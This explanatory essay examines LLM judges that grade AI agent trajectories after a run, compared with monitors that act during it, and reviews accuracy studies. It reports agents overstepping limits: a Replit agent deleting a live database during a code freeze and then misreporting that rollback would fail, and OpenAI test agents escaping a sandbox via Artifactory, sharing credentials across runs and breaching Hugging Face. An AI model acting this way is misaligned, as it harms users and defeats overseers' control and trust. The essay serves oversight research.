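# Judging AI agents after the run ends: late verdicts, growing cost and the incremental alternatives

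## Agents, their traces and the models that grade them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task largely on its own. It runs commands or calls other software, reads the results and continues until it produces a final answer. One run can involve hundreds of such actions, more than most people will read, so developers often give the record of the run to another language model. They ask it whether the agent did the job and whether it did anything it should not have done. A model in this role is an LLM (large language model) judge, and a judge that reads the record only after the run has ended is a post-hoc judge. Developers use post-hoc judges to compare agents in tests, find out why a run failed and look for misbehaviour in agents already in use. Critics object that the verdict comes late and that reading such long records is costly, and some of them have built judges that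 work while the agent is still running.

### The loop and its record

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". A tool is software that the model can call, such as a command line, a web search or a database. Anthropic contrasts agents with workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of operations in advance. In an agent, the model picks the next action itself, so nobody knows beforehand how many actions a task will take. Developers therefore commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

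*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own machine. The program around the model (the harness) assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer prompt. The loop ends when the model responds with a message for the user and no further tool call.

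A step is one pass through the loop, usually an action and its result. In Bolin's example, a step adds three items to the log: some reasoning, the tool call with its arguments, and the output. The reasoning item contains a readable summary and an encrypted block, so a human or model reading that log sees only a summary of the reasoning.

The trajectory, also called the trace or transcript, is the ordered record of all the steps in a run. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes a run of n steps as τ = (t₀, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁), where each entry t holds the acting agent's role, its action and the resulting content. The role is included because the paper's systems contain several agents. A prefix is the part of the trajectory that exists so far, (t₀, …, tₖ). In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with the previous one unchanged, so successive prompts form a series of prefixes. But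 when the text passes a set limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter stand-in, and a developer who wants the complete trajectory then needs a log kept separately from the prompt.

The term "step" avoids the ambiguity of "turn", which has different meanings in this literature. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls, while Zhang and colleagues use it for a single entry in the record.

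For example, a coding agent might be told to remove unused files from a project. It runs for 40 steps, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which models process text). At step 12, the agent deletes a directory that the project still uses. Nothing stops it, and the remaining 28 steps build on the mistake. The finished trajectory is 40,000 tokens long, and the deletion appears within the first 12,000.

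### From grading answers to grading agents

LLM judges were first used on much shorter material. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the method and tested it on chatbot answers. The judge picked the better of two answers, scored a single answer, or graded an answer using a reference solution. GPT-4, the strongest judge tested, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

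In the same study, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases when Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers. On a small set of mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution.

A judge can read all of a chatbot's answer, but an agent leaves behind files, database entries and a long history. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argued that grading only the final result reveals too little about a system that works step by step, and compared it to testing a student with multiple-choice questions. They built a benchmark of 55 AI development tasks, broken down into 365 requirements, and ran three coding agents on it. Three human experts then spent 86.5 hours reviewing the results and debating them until they reached a consensus.

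Zhuge and colleagues compared a plain LLM judge and an agentic judge, which could locate and open the files it needed, against that consensus. The agentic judge matched the humans on 84% to 92% of the requirements, depending on which coding agent it assessed and whether it also had a carefully collected trajectory. The plain judge matched them on 60% to 84%. The 84% somewhat overstates its accuracy, because it came from a coding agent that met few requirements, so a judge could score well by mostly answering no. The agentic judge cost about $31 for the whole benchmark, compared with an estimated $1,300 for the humans at $15 an hour.

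Two details of that experiment matter for judges that work during a run. Zhuge and colleagues tried giving their judge a memory of its earlier verdicts, but this made its judgments worse because one wrong verdict could lead to others. They also present intermediate feedback as the great promise of the approach, but their experiment assessed files and trajectories that the coding agents had already finished producing. They left correcting an agent "on the fly" to later work.

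*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines an ordinary LLM judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is the context given to the judge (such as a rubric or a reference answer), and ŷ is the verdict. It reserves the name Agent-as-a-Judge for evaluators that carry out explicit checks and use the findings, for example by querying a database or running code again. The formula doesn't specify when the judge runs, so x can be a finished trajectory or a prefix of one. Even an evaluator with many tools is post-hoc if it starts work after the agent has stopped.

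### One audit, from log to verdict

Suppose the clean-up agent has finished step 40 and a post-hoc judge will assess the run. A program first converts the log to text. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), a small open-source toolkit for testing judges, offers two formats. The compact format lists each tool call with its arguments and result, and the full format also includes the model's thoughts before each action. In the compact format, the judge would receive the delete command from step 12 without any reason the agent had recorded for it, which probably matters a good deal if the judge has to decide whether the deletion was an honest mistake.

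Text trajectories are easier to grade than those containing screenshots. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate a computer through its screen, puts an entire trajectory into one request, with up to hundreds of screenshots and around 500 megabytes of data. Of the models tried as judges, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle such requests.

The program then adds a rubric, the criteria for the verdict. One prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, gives the agent's original instruction and the trajectory, followed by short guidelines to be impartial, check whether the run completes the instruction, look for errors and explain the reasoning. A developer worried about deletions would want to add a question about them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends using a separate judge for each criterion rather than one for all of them, and regularly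 comparing the judges' verdicts with those of human experts. It also recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it has too little information, so that it does not make something up.

"Unknown" could well be the right answer for the clean-up agent. If no command in the log searched the project for references to the directory, and no later error revealed that something needed it, a judge can't tell from the log whether the directory was in use. You et al. treat this as the basic limit of a judge that sees only the material it is given, because that text doesn't include the current state of the files.

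The judge model then processes the whole prompt and produces its reasons and its verdict. Under the *AJ-Bench* prompt, the judge must write its analysis first, then TRUE or FALSE in a fixed format that a program can extract. Some set-ups query the judge more than once. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow prescribed procedures, the judge answers each question five times, and the average decides the result. The resulting score or label is attached to the trace. OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a guide for developers, describes using such labels to locate mistakes, compare versions of an agent and confirm improvements, all of which concern later runs.

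### What the judge reads, and when

Designing a judge involves two choices that are easy to confuse. The first is what to grade, which can be the final answer, the whole trajectory or a single step. The second is when to grade, which can be before an action takes effect, during the run or after it.

A judge can detect only the faults that show in the material it is given. The clean-up agent might end with a message that the unused files are gone, and a judge that reads only this message would find no fault. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, found that when faults leave the final reply unchanged, such a judge flags faulty runs exactly as often as clean ones, because its input is the same in both cases. *AgentLTL* therefore distinguishes a trace-blind judge, which gets the question and the answer, from a trace-aware judge, which also gets the record of tool calls. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper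 on detecting unfaithful behaviour from a model's internal activity, includes in its comparisons an intermediate judge that reads the final answer and the last 30% of the trajectory. For the clean-up agent, this judge would read steps 29 to 40 and miss the deletion.

In a blocking check, the agent has to wait because the harness holds back a step, such as the delete command at step 12, until a judge approves it. A judge can also check asynchronously, reading the steps as they come in while the agent carries on. An incremental judge gives a verdict on each new prefix, whether or not the agent waits for it. Zhang and colleagues call this task online auditing. "Monitor" is a broader term for any automatic check on an agent's behaviour, including a simple rule that blocks every delete command outside a named folder.

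The two choices constrain each other only a little. A judge can assess a final answer only once the run ends, but it can assess a single step at any time after the agent takes it, including long after the run. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges, has a judge assess each model call in a trajectory using only the information that the agent had at that point. This imitates the position of an incremental judge, which cannot see later steps, without requiring a live agent. Researchers can withhold later steps in this way for any finished run.

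### Failing at the task and overstepping

A judge may be looking for failure at the task or for unauthorised or harmful action, and the two require different evidence. According to Anthropic, Descript, whose agent edits videos, built its evaluations around three demands. Two of them, "don't break things" and "do what I asked", are close to this distinction. The clean-up agent violates both, but many runs violate only one. An agent that adds up a column of figures wrongly has failed at the task without exceeding its authority. An agent that deletes a directory it had no permission to touch, then notices and restores it from a backup, may still complete the task.

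Anthropic's guide advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took, since agents regularly find valid routes that nobody anticipated. This seems right for judging task success. The guide separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation is in the database. The advice works badly for judging unauthorised action, because the offence may lie entirely in the path, as in the backup case, where the outcome shows nothing wrong.

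One of the guide's examples doesn't fit clearly under either target. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the booking policy. Anthropic counts this as a better solution for the user, though the airline might disagree.

Each target has its own critical step. The decisive error is the step in a failed run whose correction would have turned failure into success. The divergence point is the first step where the agent does something it was not authorised to do. For the clean-up agent, both are step 12, provided that the agent could not have repaired the damage later. In other runs they can be different steps, and a run can have one without the other.

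Zhang and colleagues label a trajectory "safe" if it succeeds and contains no decisive error, and they note that this differs from safety in the sense of AI alignment. Good performance on their "unsafe" runs therefore shows that a judge can spot botched mathematics, code and web tasks, but not that it would spot an agent that competently does something forbidden.

Both objections to post-hoc judging apply whatever the judge's target is. The verdict arrives after the run has ended, too late to stop anything that happened in it. The judge also has to read the whole record, so the cost of a verdict grows with the length of the run.

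## What a judge of a finished run sees, and how accurate it is

Judging late has some advantages. Suppose that at step 31 the clean-up agent builds the project, and the build fails because a file from the deleted directory is missing. A judge at step 12 would have seen only a delete command much like the others in a clean-up. A post-hoc judge also sees the failed build and can infer from it that the deletion was a mistake.

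A post-hoc judge can also use the outcome, such as whether the tests passed, if someone supplies it. It gives one verdict per run, so it has one chance to raise a false alarm, while an incremental judge would have 40 on this run. The agent never has to wait for the post-hoc judge.

Whether LLM judges make good use of the extra evidence is a separate question, and the results so far are mixed.

### Finding the step that went wrong

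Failure attribution means working out which step caused a run to fail and, in a system with several agents, which agent took it. It relies heavily on hindsight. *PIVOT* (2026), a method for improving agents by revising their trajectories, starts from a wrong final answer and works backwards to the earliest decision where a different choice would plausibly have led to the right answer. AgentDebug analyses trajectories to locate errors or guide corrective feedback, and *ProbeAgent* (2026) groups it with a similar tool, AgentRx.

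*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the decisive error in a failed run. An agent's action at a given step is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, while keeping the earlier steps the same and adjusting the later ones to match, would turn the failure into a success. If a run contains several such errors, the earliest one counts.

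The Who&When dataset contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts read the logs and chose the responsible agent and step, which took them about 84 hours in total. Before discussing their labels, they were unsure of 15% to 30% of them, so the reference answers also depend on a fair amount of judgement.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the same errors in three ways. In the all-at-once method, it read the whole log and named an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it received the log one step at a time and stopped at the first step it considered a mistake. In binary search, it repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error until one step was left.

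The all-at-once method, in which the judge sees the entire run, was best at naming the agent at fault, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Its average accuracy at naming the step where the fault occurred was about 8.7%, worse than the roughly 11.6% expected from random guessing. The step-by-step method was best at naming the step, but it averaged only 14.2%.

In half of the tests, GPT-4o also had the correct answer to the task. This improved its accuracy at naming the agent for every method and type of system. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that it also improved accuracy at naming the step in all cases, but their results include exceptions. On the one hand-designed system, for example, the step-by-step method scored 7.0% with the answer and 8.8% without it.

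Accuracy also fell as logs got longer, and for logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy at identifying the faulty step. The verdicts were more useful when combined across runs. On the hand-designed system, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failure, which is probably enough for a developer to know where to start.

Judges newer than GPT-4o still have trouble with this task. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the step a judge names is the one that ruined the run. They reconstructed intermediate states of failed coding runs and restarted the agent from them to estimate V(hₜ), the probability of success given the history h up to step t. If a step ruined the run, V should drop there.

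It didn't drop for 66% of the steps that four frontier judges named. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step, and judges from different model families agreed on the exact step in 21 of 57 cases. The newest judges also found mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs.

Not all of these should count as errors by the judges. An agent can make a real mistake and then recover, or make one in a run that was already hopeless, where V was too low to drop. But a developer who wants to know what to fix needs the cause of the failure, and these judges mostly flagged something else.

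### When recall is not detection

Identifying the step where a run went wrong is harder than detecting that something went wrong. To measure detection, Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk in which a script handles each request correctly. A program then changes one action in a correct run and replays the rest, so every label is exact. The resulting 400 trajectories consist of 100 clean runs and 300 with one fault each, split evenly among six fault types. Four of the types, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer is eligible, don't change the final reply to the customer.

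One judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, read only the customer's request and the final reply. Its recall ranged from 34% to 76% on the four types of fault that never show in the reply. As noted earlier, such a judge flags faulty and clean runs equally often, so these recall figures overstate its usefulness.

The judge's recall only reflects how readily it flags any run. It objected to the replies in 13 of the 17 clean runs where the customer received a full refund. If someone hides a fault in each of those 17 runs without changing the reply, the judge will flag the same 13, and its recall will be 76%.

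Mohammadi's remedy is paired discrimination, which compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from (its parent):

Δ = average of [ŷ(τ) − ŷ(τ₀)]

Here τ is the faulty run, τ₀ is its clean parent, and ŷ is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 if it does not. Δ is +1 for a judge that flags every faulty run and no clean parent, and 0 for one that flags both equally often, however high its recall. The reply-only judge scored exactly 0 on all four types. When Mohammadi reran it on the same input with a newer version of the software that serves the model, its recall on those types fell to between 20% and 26%, and Δ was still 0.

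An even more extreme case was a smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, which could read every step and flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99%, but it was useless because it flagged almost every run.

The 14-billion-parameter model did far better when it received all the steps and an instruction to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults of the four types and none of the 100 clean runs, a Δ of +1.00. To find out whether the extra information or the instruction made the difference, Mohammadi varied them separately:

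| The judge reads | The judge's task | Δ on faults that leave the reply unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | About 0 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | +0.69 |
| All steps | Check each step | +1.00 |

The judge needed to see the agent's steps, but the instruction on what to assess mattered mainly for subtler faults. When the judge saw everything but was told to assess only the reply, it still caught all 100 refunds in which the agent skipped the check or paid the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent called the wrong tool.

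The perfect score may overstate how accurate the judge would be on real runs. In 75 of the 200 runs, the reply stated a different amount from the one the agent refunded, a clue that real runs would probably lack. The judge also rarely checked the reply against the steps. In 50 runs the reply contained an invented promise, and the judge caught 9 of these promises, 8 of which had the same wording. The 100 clean runs are also too few to rule out a false alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, a rate that high would make almost half of the judge's alarms false.

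Mohammadi also let a model drive the agent for 60 episodes, and the same judge did much worse on these. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty episodes, of which the judge flagged 6. In the 7 it passed, the agent had looked up the order and then stopped, replying as if the issue were resolved. None of the injected faults resembled this.

### One call for the whole trace, or one for each part

Real traces are much longer than those at the support desk, whose script has about six steps. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collects 148 traces from agents that answered research questions from the GAIA benchmark or fixed software bugs from SWE-bench. Human annotators marked 841 errors in them. The bug-fixing traces averaged around 600,000 tokens, and the judge had to identify the type and location of each error in a single call.

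The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the type and location of 18.3% of errors in the GAIA traces and 5.0% in the SWE-bench traces. Three of the eight models could not process the SWE-bench set because its traces exceeded their context windows, the amount of text a model can take in. Scores fell as traces got longer. These results are from the spring of 2025 and are weak evidence of what current models can do, but they shaped later work.

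In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) wait until the agent has finished, then split the trace into spans and assess each one separately. A span is one logged unit of activity, such as a model call or a tool call. A judge scores each span from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether the reasoning is sound and whether the tool call achieved its purpose. Further checks cover the whole run, such as whether the agent kept repeating the same call. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

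One example shows why they kept both kinds of check. An agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video and invented them instead. The span checks caught the invented answer and a badly formed tool call. They missed that the agent had searched for the wrong things and kept repeating failed calls, because no single span shows either problem. The overall checks caught both of those problems and the invented answer, but missed the badly formed call.

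Madvil and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 inside this framework with GPT-5.4 reading the full trace in one call:

| | GAIA, one call | GAIA, by span | SWE-bench, one call | SWE-bench, by span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location correct | 29.2% | 82.3% | 7.0% | 86.0% |
| Location and type correct | 14.6% | 61.6% | 1.4% | 63.8% |
| Score for error types (F1, out of 1) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.504 | 0.698 |
| Traces too long to process | 6.0% | 0% | 22.6% | 0% |

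The gap is very large for the location of an error and much smaller for its type. A model that reads the whole run at once can apparently identify the type of error but has difficulty locating it, which fits the pattern in Who&When.

It's less clear how much of the gap comes from the splitting. Madvil and colleagues define location accuracy as the share of flagged spans that a human annotator also marked. This measures precision, so errors the judge misses don't lower it. The framework also uses its own scoring questions and another language model to translate its findings into TRAIL's categories.

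The scores for the single call are also strangely low. According to Deshpande and colleagues, annotators marked errors in 383 of 977 GAIA spans and 192 of 1,010 SWE-bench spans. Picking spans at random would therefore score roughly 39% and 19%, well above GPT-5.4's scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much older model, had scored 54.6% on GAIA. My best guess is that GPT-5.4 often failed at something more basic than diagnosis, such as copying the right span's identifier out of a huge file.

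The labels can also be inconsistent. Madvil and colleagues found a trace in which the agent repeated the same malformed call, and the annotators blamed the tool's span in two steps and the model's span in the next two. Even with all of these objections, splitting the trace clearly solves the overflow problem and probably still makes locating errors much more accurate.

### A judge that rarely says no

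A judge can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), Im ran 2,160 episodes of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers and can change a database. The benchmark scores each episode by comparing the final database with the correct one. A company running such an agent normally has no correct database, so Im also used an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which read the transcript and the tool calls.

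When the judge assessed the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2% of episodes, and nearly all of the disagreement came from the judge passing 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed.

The benchmark's scoring, rather than the judge, might have been at fault, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand. After weighting these to represent the full set, they estimated that the judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%. The judge passed all 11 of the labelled episodes in which the agent had made a change that the airline's or shop's policy did not allow, such as cancelling a reservation it should have left alone.

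Im's program cut any transcript longer than 12,000 characters down to its beginning and end, which could have removed a forbidden cancellation from the middle. This affected 57 of the 120 labelled episodes. When Im repeated the test with full transcripts, agreement with the human labels rose by at most two percentage points, and the judge still passed 10 of the 11. Adding the policy document to the prompt didn't help this judge either.

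A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped somewhat. Without the policy document, it passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes, and its wrong passes and wrong fails were about equally common. Adding the policy document made it stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the humans considered entirely correct.

A simple rule with no language model also caught all 11. It checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. Someone has to specify in advance whether each kind of request calls for a change. The rule also can't detect a change that was called for but wrong in its details, and it missed 25 such episodes. Even so, no LLM judge in the study was significantly better than this rule at assessing whether the agent had handled the task correctly.

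The human labels are a weak point because Im was one of the two annotators and the other worked at Im's organisation. The annotators also agreed poorly on whether the agent had followed the policy, and no automatic method beat always answering "compliant" on that question.

### Which weaknesses come from judging late

Very few of these errors depend much on when the judge reads the run. Im's judge was lenient because of the model and the prompt, and nothing obvious would make it stricter if it read the same conversation while the agent was still working. Mohammadi's reply-only judge lacked the evidence it needed, and a judge that works during the run can lack evidence too.

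Im found an example of this in a blocking check from the same experiment. The check read only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode, the status of a customer's order appeared at character 950, so the check rejected a legitimate change to the order five times, and the system then ended the episode without making the change. Cutting the transcript had made little difference to the post-hoc judge.

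Judges have trouble with long traces when they read everything in one call. This is a common way to judge a finished run, but the span-by-span framework shows that a finished run can also be judged in parts. An incremental judge can have the same trouble if it rereads the whole prefix at every step, because by step 130 it is reading a log of 130 steps.

One possible bias does depend on having finished runs to compare. Judges of ordinary text tend to prefer longer answers, and KC suggests that judges of agents may likewise prefer longer trajectories, though this is still an open question. *BabelJudge* includes a test that pads a correct trajectory with redundant steps and counts how often the judge prefers the padded version. KC has published results only for text answers, where a small judge preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of English cases and 25% of Hindi ones, with ten reference answers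 per language.

An incremental judge will probably have most of these problems too, and it also lacks hindsight. The step-by-step method in Who&When gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost without hindsight, since it has to decide before it reaches the later steps. Without the correct answer to the task, it named the right agent in 26% to 33% of cases, depending on the type of system, compared with 51% to 53% for the method that read the whole log. Some of that difference may come from its rule of stopping at the first suspected mistake, which an incremental judge need not follow. But the step-by-step method was usually better at finding the exact step, which may matter more than identifying the agent responsible if the judge is supposed to interrupt the agent.

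## Why a verdict after the last step can come too late

A judge that works during a run gives up hindsight in exchange for the chance to stop the agent. Zhang and colleagues argue that the chance is worth having. Before a post-hoc diagnosis arrives, they write, the agents have used up further tool calls and outside resources, and "may have triggered irreversible side effects". Spelled out, the argument is:

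1. The agent does the harm at some step before the run ends.
2. Nobody can fully undo that harm afterwards.
3. The verdict doesn't exist until the run has ended.
4. So the verdict cannot prevent the harm.

The argument is valid, and its premise about timing is true because a post-hoc judge, by definition, gives its verdict after the run ends. Whether the argument applies to a given run depends on whether the harm happens before the end and whether someone can undo it.

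The conclusion covers only harm in the run that the judge reads, so a late verdict can still prevent the same harm in the next run. An earlier verdict can prevent harm only if a person or a program receives it and acts on it in time, which did not happen in the largest real case so far.

Even if everything can be restored, a late verdict lets the agent keep working after its mistake, which costs money and can make the repair harder. When the clean-up agent's build fails at step 31, for example, the agent might rewrite the code that needed the missing file until the build passes. Someone would then have to undo those changes as well as restore the directory. Zhang and colleagues note that in systems with several agents, later agents easily accept an early error and build on it.

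How much an early alarm saves depends on the kind of harm. In *StepShield*, a benchmark for how promptly monitors react, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) compare two detectors with the same 90% accuracy. One flags a 20-step run at step 4 and the other at the last step. They credit the earlier one with preventing 80% of the later harmful actions. That figure is the share of steps still to come, so it assumes that harm builds up evenly over the run. That assumption is roughly right for an agent that hijacks a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. But if an agent deletes a database at step 3, an alarm at step 4 saves only the cost of the remaining steps.

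### Three moments in one run

In the clean-up example so far, everything goes wrong at step 12. Suppose instead that the user told the agent to leave write-protected directories alone. At step 9 the agent removes the protection from a directory, and at step 12 it deletes the directory. An administrator, but not the agent, can restore the disk from a snapshot the machine saved the night before. At step 26 the agent's temporary files fill the disk, and the machine discards the snapshot to make room.

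The divergence point is now step 9, where the agent first oversteps its instructions. The decisive error is step 12, because after it the agent can no longer complete its task. The effect becomes irreversible at step 26, when the administrator loses the means to repair it.

Many runs contain only some of these moments. For instance, an agent that emails a customer's records to the wrong address has done something irreversible, even if it then completes its task perfectly.

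The intervention window is the time between the first usable sign of trouble and the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any more. For a monitor that knows the rule about protected directories, the window here runs from step 9 to step 26. An alarm at step 20 would come too late to save the run but in time to save the directory. The post-hoc verdict comes at least 14 steps after the window closes.

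Without the snapshot and the warning at step 9, the first sign of trouble is the delete command, which takes effect at once and leaves almost no time to intervene. Judging each step as it comes in doesn't solve this. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the auditor reads the record up to and including step k, and an alarm halts the system before step k+1. But the entry for step k already contains the result of the action, so the directory is gone by the time the auditor reads the command. Only a check that can block the command before it runs would be early enough. Zhang and colleagues make the timing argument against post-hoc judges, but it also applies to their own auditor when the harm takes a single step.

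### The formula for the decisive error

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the decisive error and then explain it in words, but the explanation doesn't match the formula, and the difference matters for timing.

Let Ω be 1 for a run that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. In a failed run, the formula places the decisive error at step

k* = min { k : Ω(t₀, …, tₖ₋₁, t̃, σ) = 1 for some t̃ and some σ }

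Here t̃ is a correct step that replaces step k, and σ is a sequence of later steps that the system could produce after the replacement. So k* is the earliest step at which a correction could lead to success. Zhang and colleagues then explain k* as "the earliest step whose error cannot be recovered by any downstream rollout", where a rollout is one possible continuation of the run. In the same notation, that would be

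k° = min { k : Ω(t₀, …, tₖ, σ) = 0 for every σ }

Suppose the clean-up agent's first step is to list the project's files, which is harmless. If it had read the project's documentation instead, it might well have finished the job without deleting the directory. The first step therefore satisfies the formula, and because the formula takes the earliest such step, k* is step 1, whereas k° is step 12. k* is also the first step in any other failed run on a task that the system sometimes completes.

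Presumably the formula is meant to cover only steps at which the agent made an error, since Zhang and colleagues call t̃ a correction. That condition helps, but the formula can still pick an error the agent recovers from. Suppose the agent mistypes a path at step 5 and fixes it at step 6. The formula gives step 5, because a run without the slip could have succeeded, even though the agent could still succeed after making it. The formula requires that success be possible with the correction, while the explanation requires that success be impossible without the correction. As long as the task was feasible at the start, k* can come earlier than k° but never later.

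k° is the useful version for the timing argument because it marks the last chance to save the run, but it's hard to establish. k° is the first step at which V, the probability of success that Shen and colleagues estimated by restarting failed runs, reaches zero. Agents choose their actions partly at random, so a few failed restarts can't confirm that V is zero. Even 20 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of about 14%.

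Zhang and colleagues' own labels rest on weaker evidence than that. They created some failed runs by inserting a faulty step into a successful run, letting the system continue and keeping the result if it failed. This shows only that the system didn't recover that time. For runs that failed naturally, language models proposed candidate steps, and further model calls voted on whether each was a real, substantial and decisive error and the earliest one. An auditor that matches these labels can find serious mistakes, but those mistakes may not be the last points at which someone could have rescued the run.

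### Damage that someone can repair

In one of the best-known cases of an AI agent causing harm, the damage could be undone. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, during a code freeze in which he had told it to change nothing. Felicia and colleagues open their paper with an incident that matches this one and call the damage irreversible. But according to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered the data himself after the agent had told him that a rollback would not work. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covers database changes.

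The deletion probably happened on 17 July. In posts from 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin wrote that it happened at the end of the previous day's work. Tom's Hardware reports that he discovered it on day 9 of the project, and those posts give the same day number. In another post from 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the rollback had worked after all. Replit's chief executive responded publicly on 20 July.

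None of these reports gives clock times for the deletion or mentions an LLM judge. The user found the damage himself, apparently within a day. The case shows a short delay but is not evidence that a judge failed.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, the agent's false claim about rollback delayed the recovery. The page still lists significant data loss as a reported result. A judge that assessed the damage from the agent's messages alone could easily have repeated the false claim.

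Rollback also loses more work the later the verdict comes. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, the feature discards all changes made after the chosen checkpoint. The repair may therefore throw away every good step the agent took between the mistake and the verdict.

A backup can restore deleted files, but it can't undo a disclosure. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*. They don't say how Meta discovered the exposure or whether a judge was in use. Ending the exposure could limit how many people saw the data, but it could not retrieve copies already made, so even a two-hour delay may be too long for this kind of harm.

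### Sandboxes that leak

An agent can do harm during a run only if it has access to something that matters. Many runs take place in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to real systems. If the clean-up agent works on a throwaway copy of the project, the deletion at step 12 does no harm, and the verdict can wait until the run ends. Srikumar and Nguyen object to relying on such limits instead of monitoring, because limits work only against failures that someone has predicted.

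The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, supports them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a sandbox that was supposed to have no access to the internet. In a technical report on the attack, OpenAI describes how the agents got out through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They went looking for the answers to the test on Hugging Face's servers. They also turned Artifactory into a message board, where agents in separate runs exchanged credentials and methods. OpenAI's account gives these dates, with times in UTC:

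| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | An internal team noticed forbidden internet access at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and let tests resume |
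| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 10 July | Posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on the message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, with the first secrets exposed at 04:38 on 11 July | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
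| 20 July | | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack |

A little over eight days passed between the first exposure of Hugging Face's secrets and the alert of 19 July, which came from a conventional security tool that picked up unusual account activity. OpenAI reports no LLM judge that read these runs for misbehaviour at the time, so the delay shows what happens without a judge, not with a slow one. OpenAI's customers can use an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run, but the agents in these tests ran without it. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had used them mainly on internal coding work and not on research runs like these.

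Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the company uses a language model to sort real warnings from noise in its security data, though not to read the agents' trajectories, and that this system flagged the break-in. By then the attackers had spent a weekend moving through several of the company's internal clusters. Hugging Face afterwards gave language models a log of more than 17,000 events, and this post-hoc analysis succeeded in reconstructing the attack and identifying the stolen credentials.

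OpenAI claims its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also ran auto-review on some of the recorded runs and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both claims are plausible, since the agents had been online for about three days before the break-in. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to this attack, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the same systems would have raised on harmless runs.

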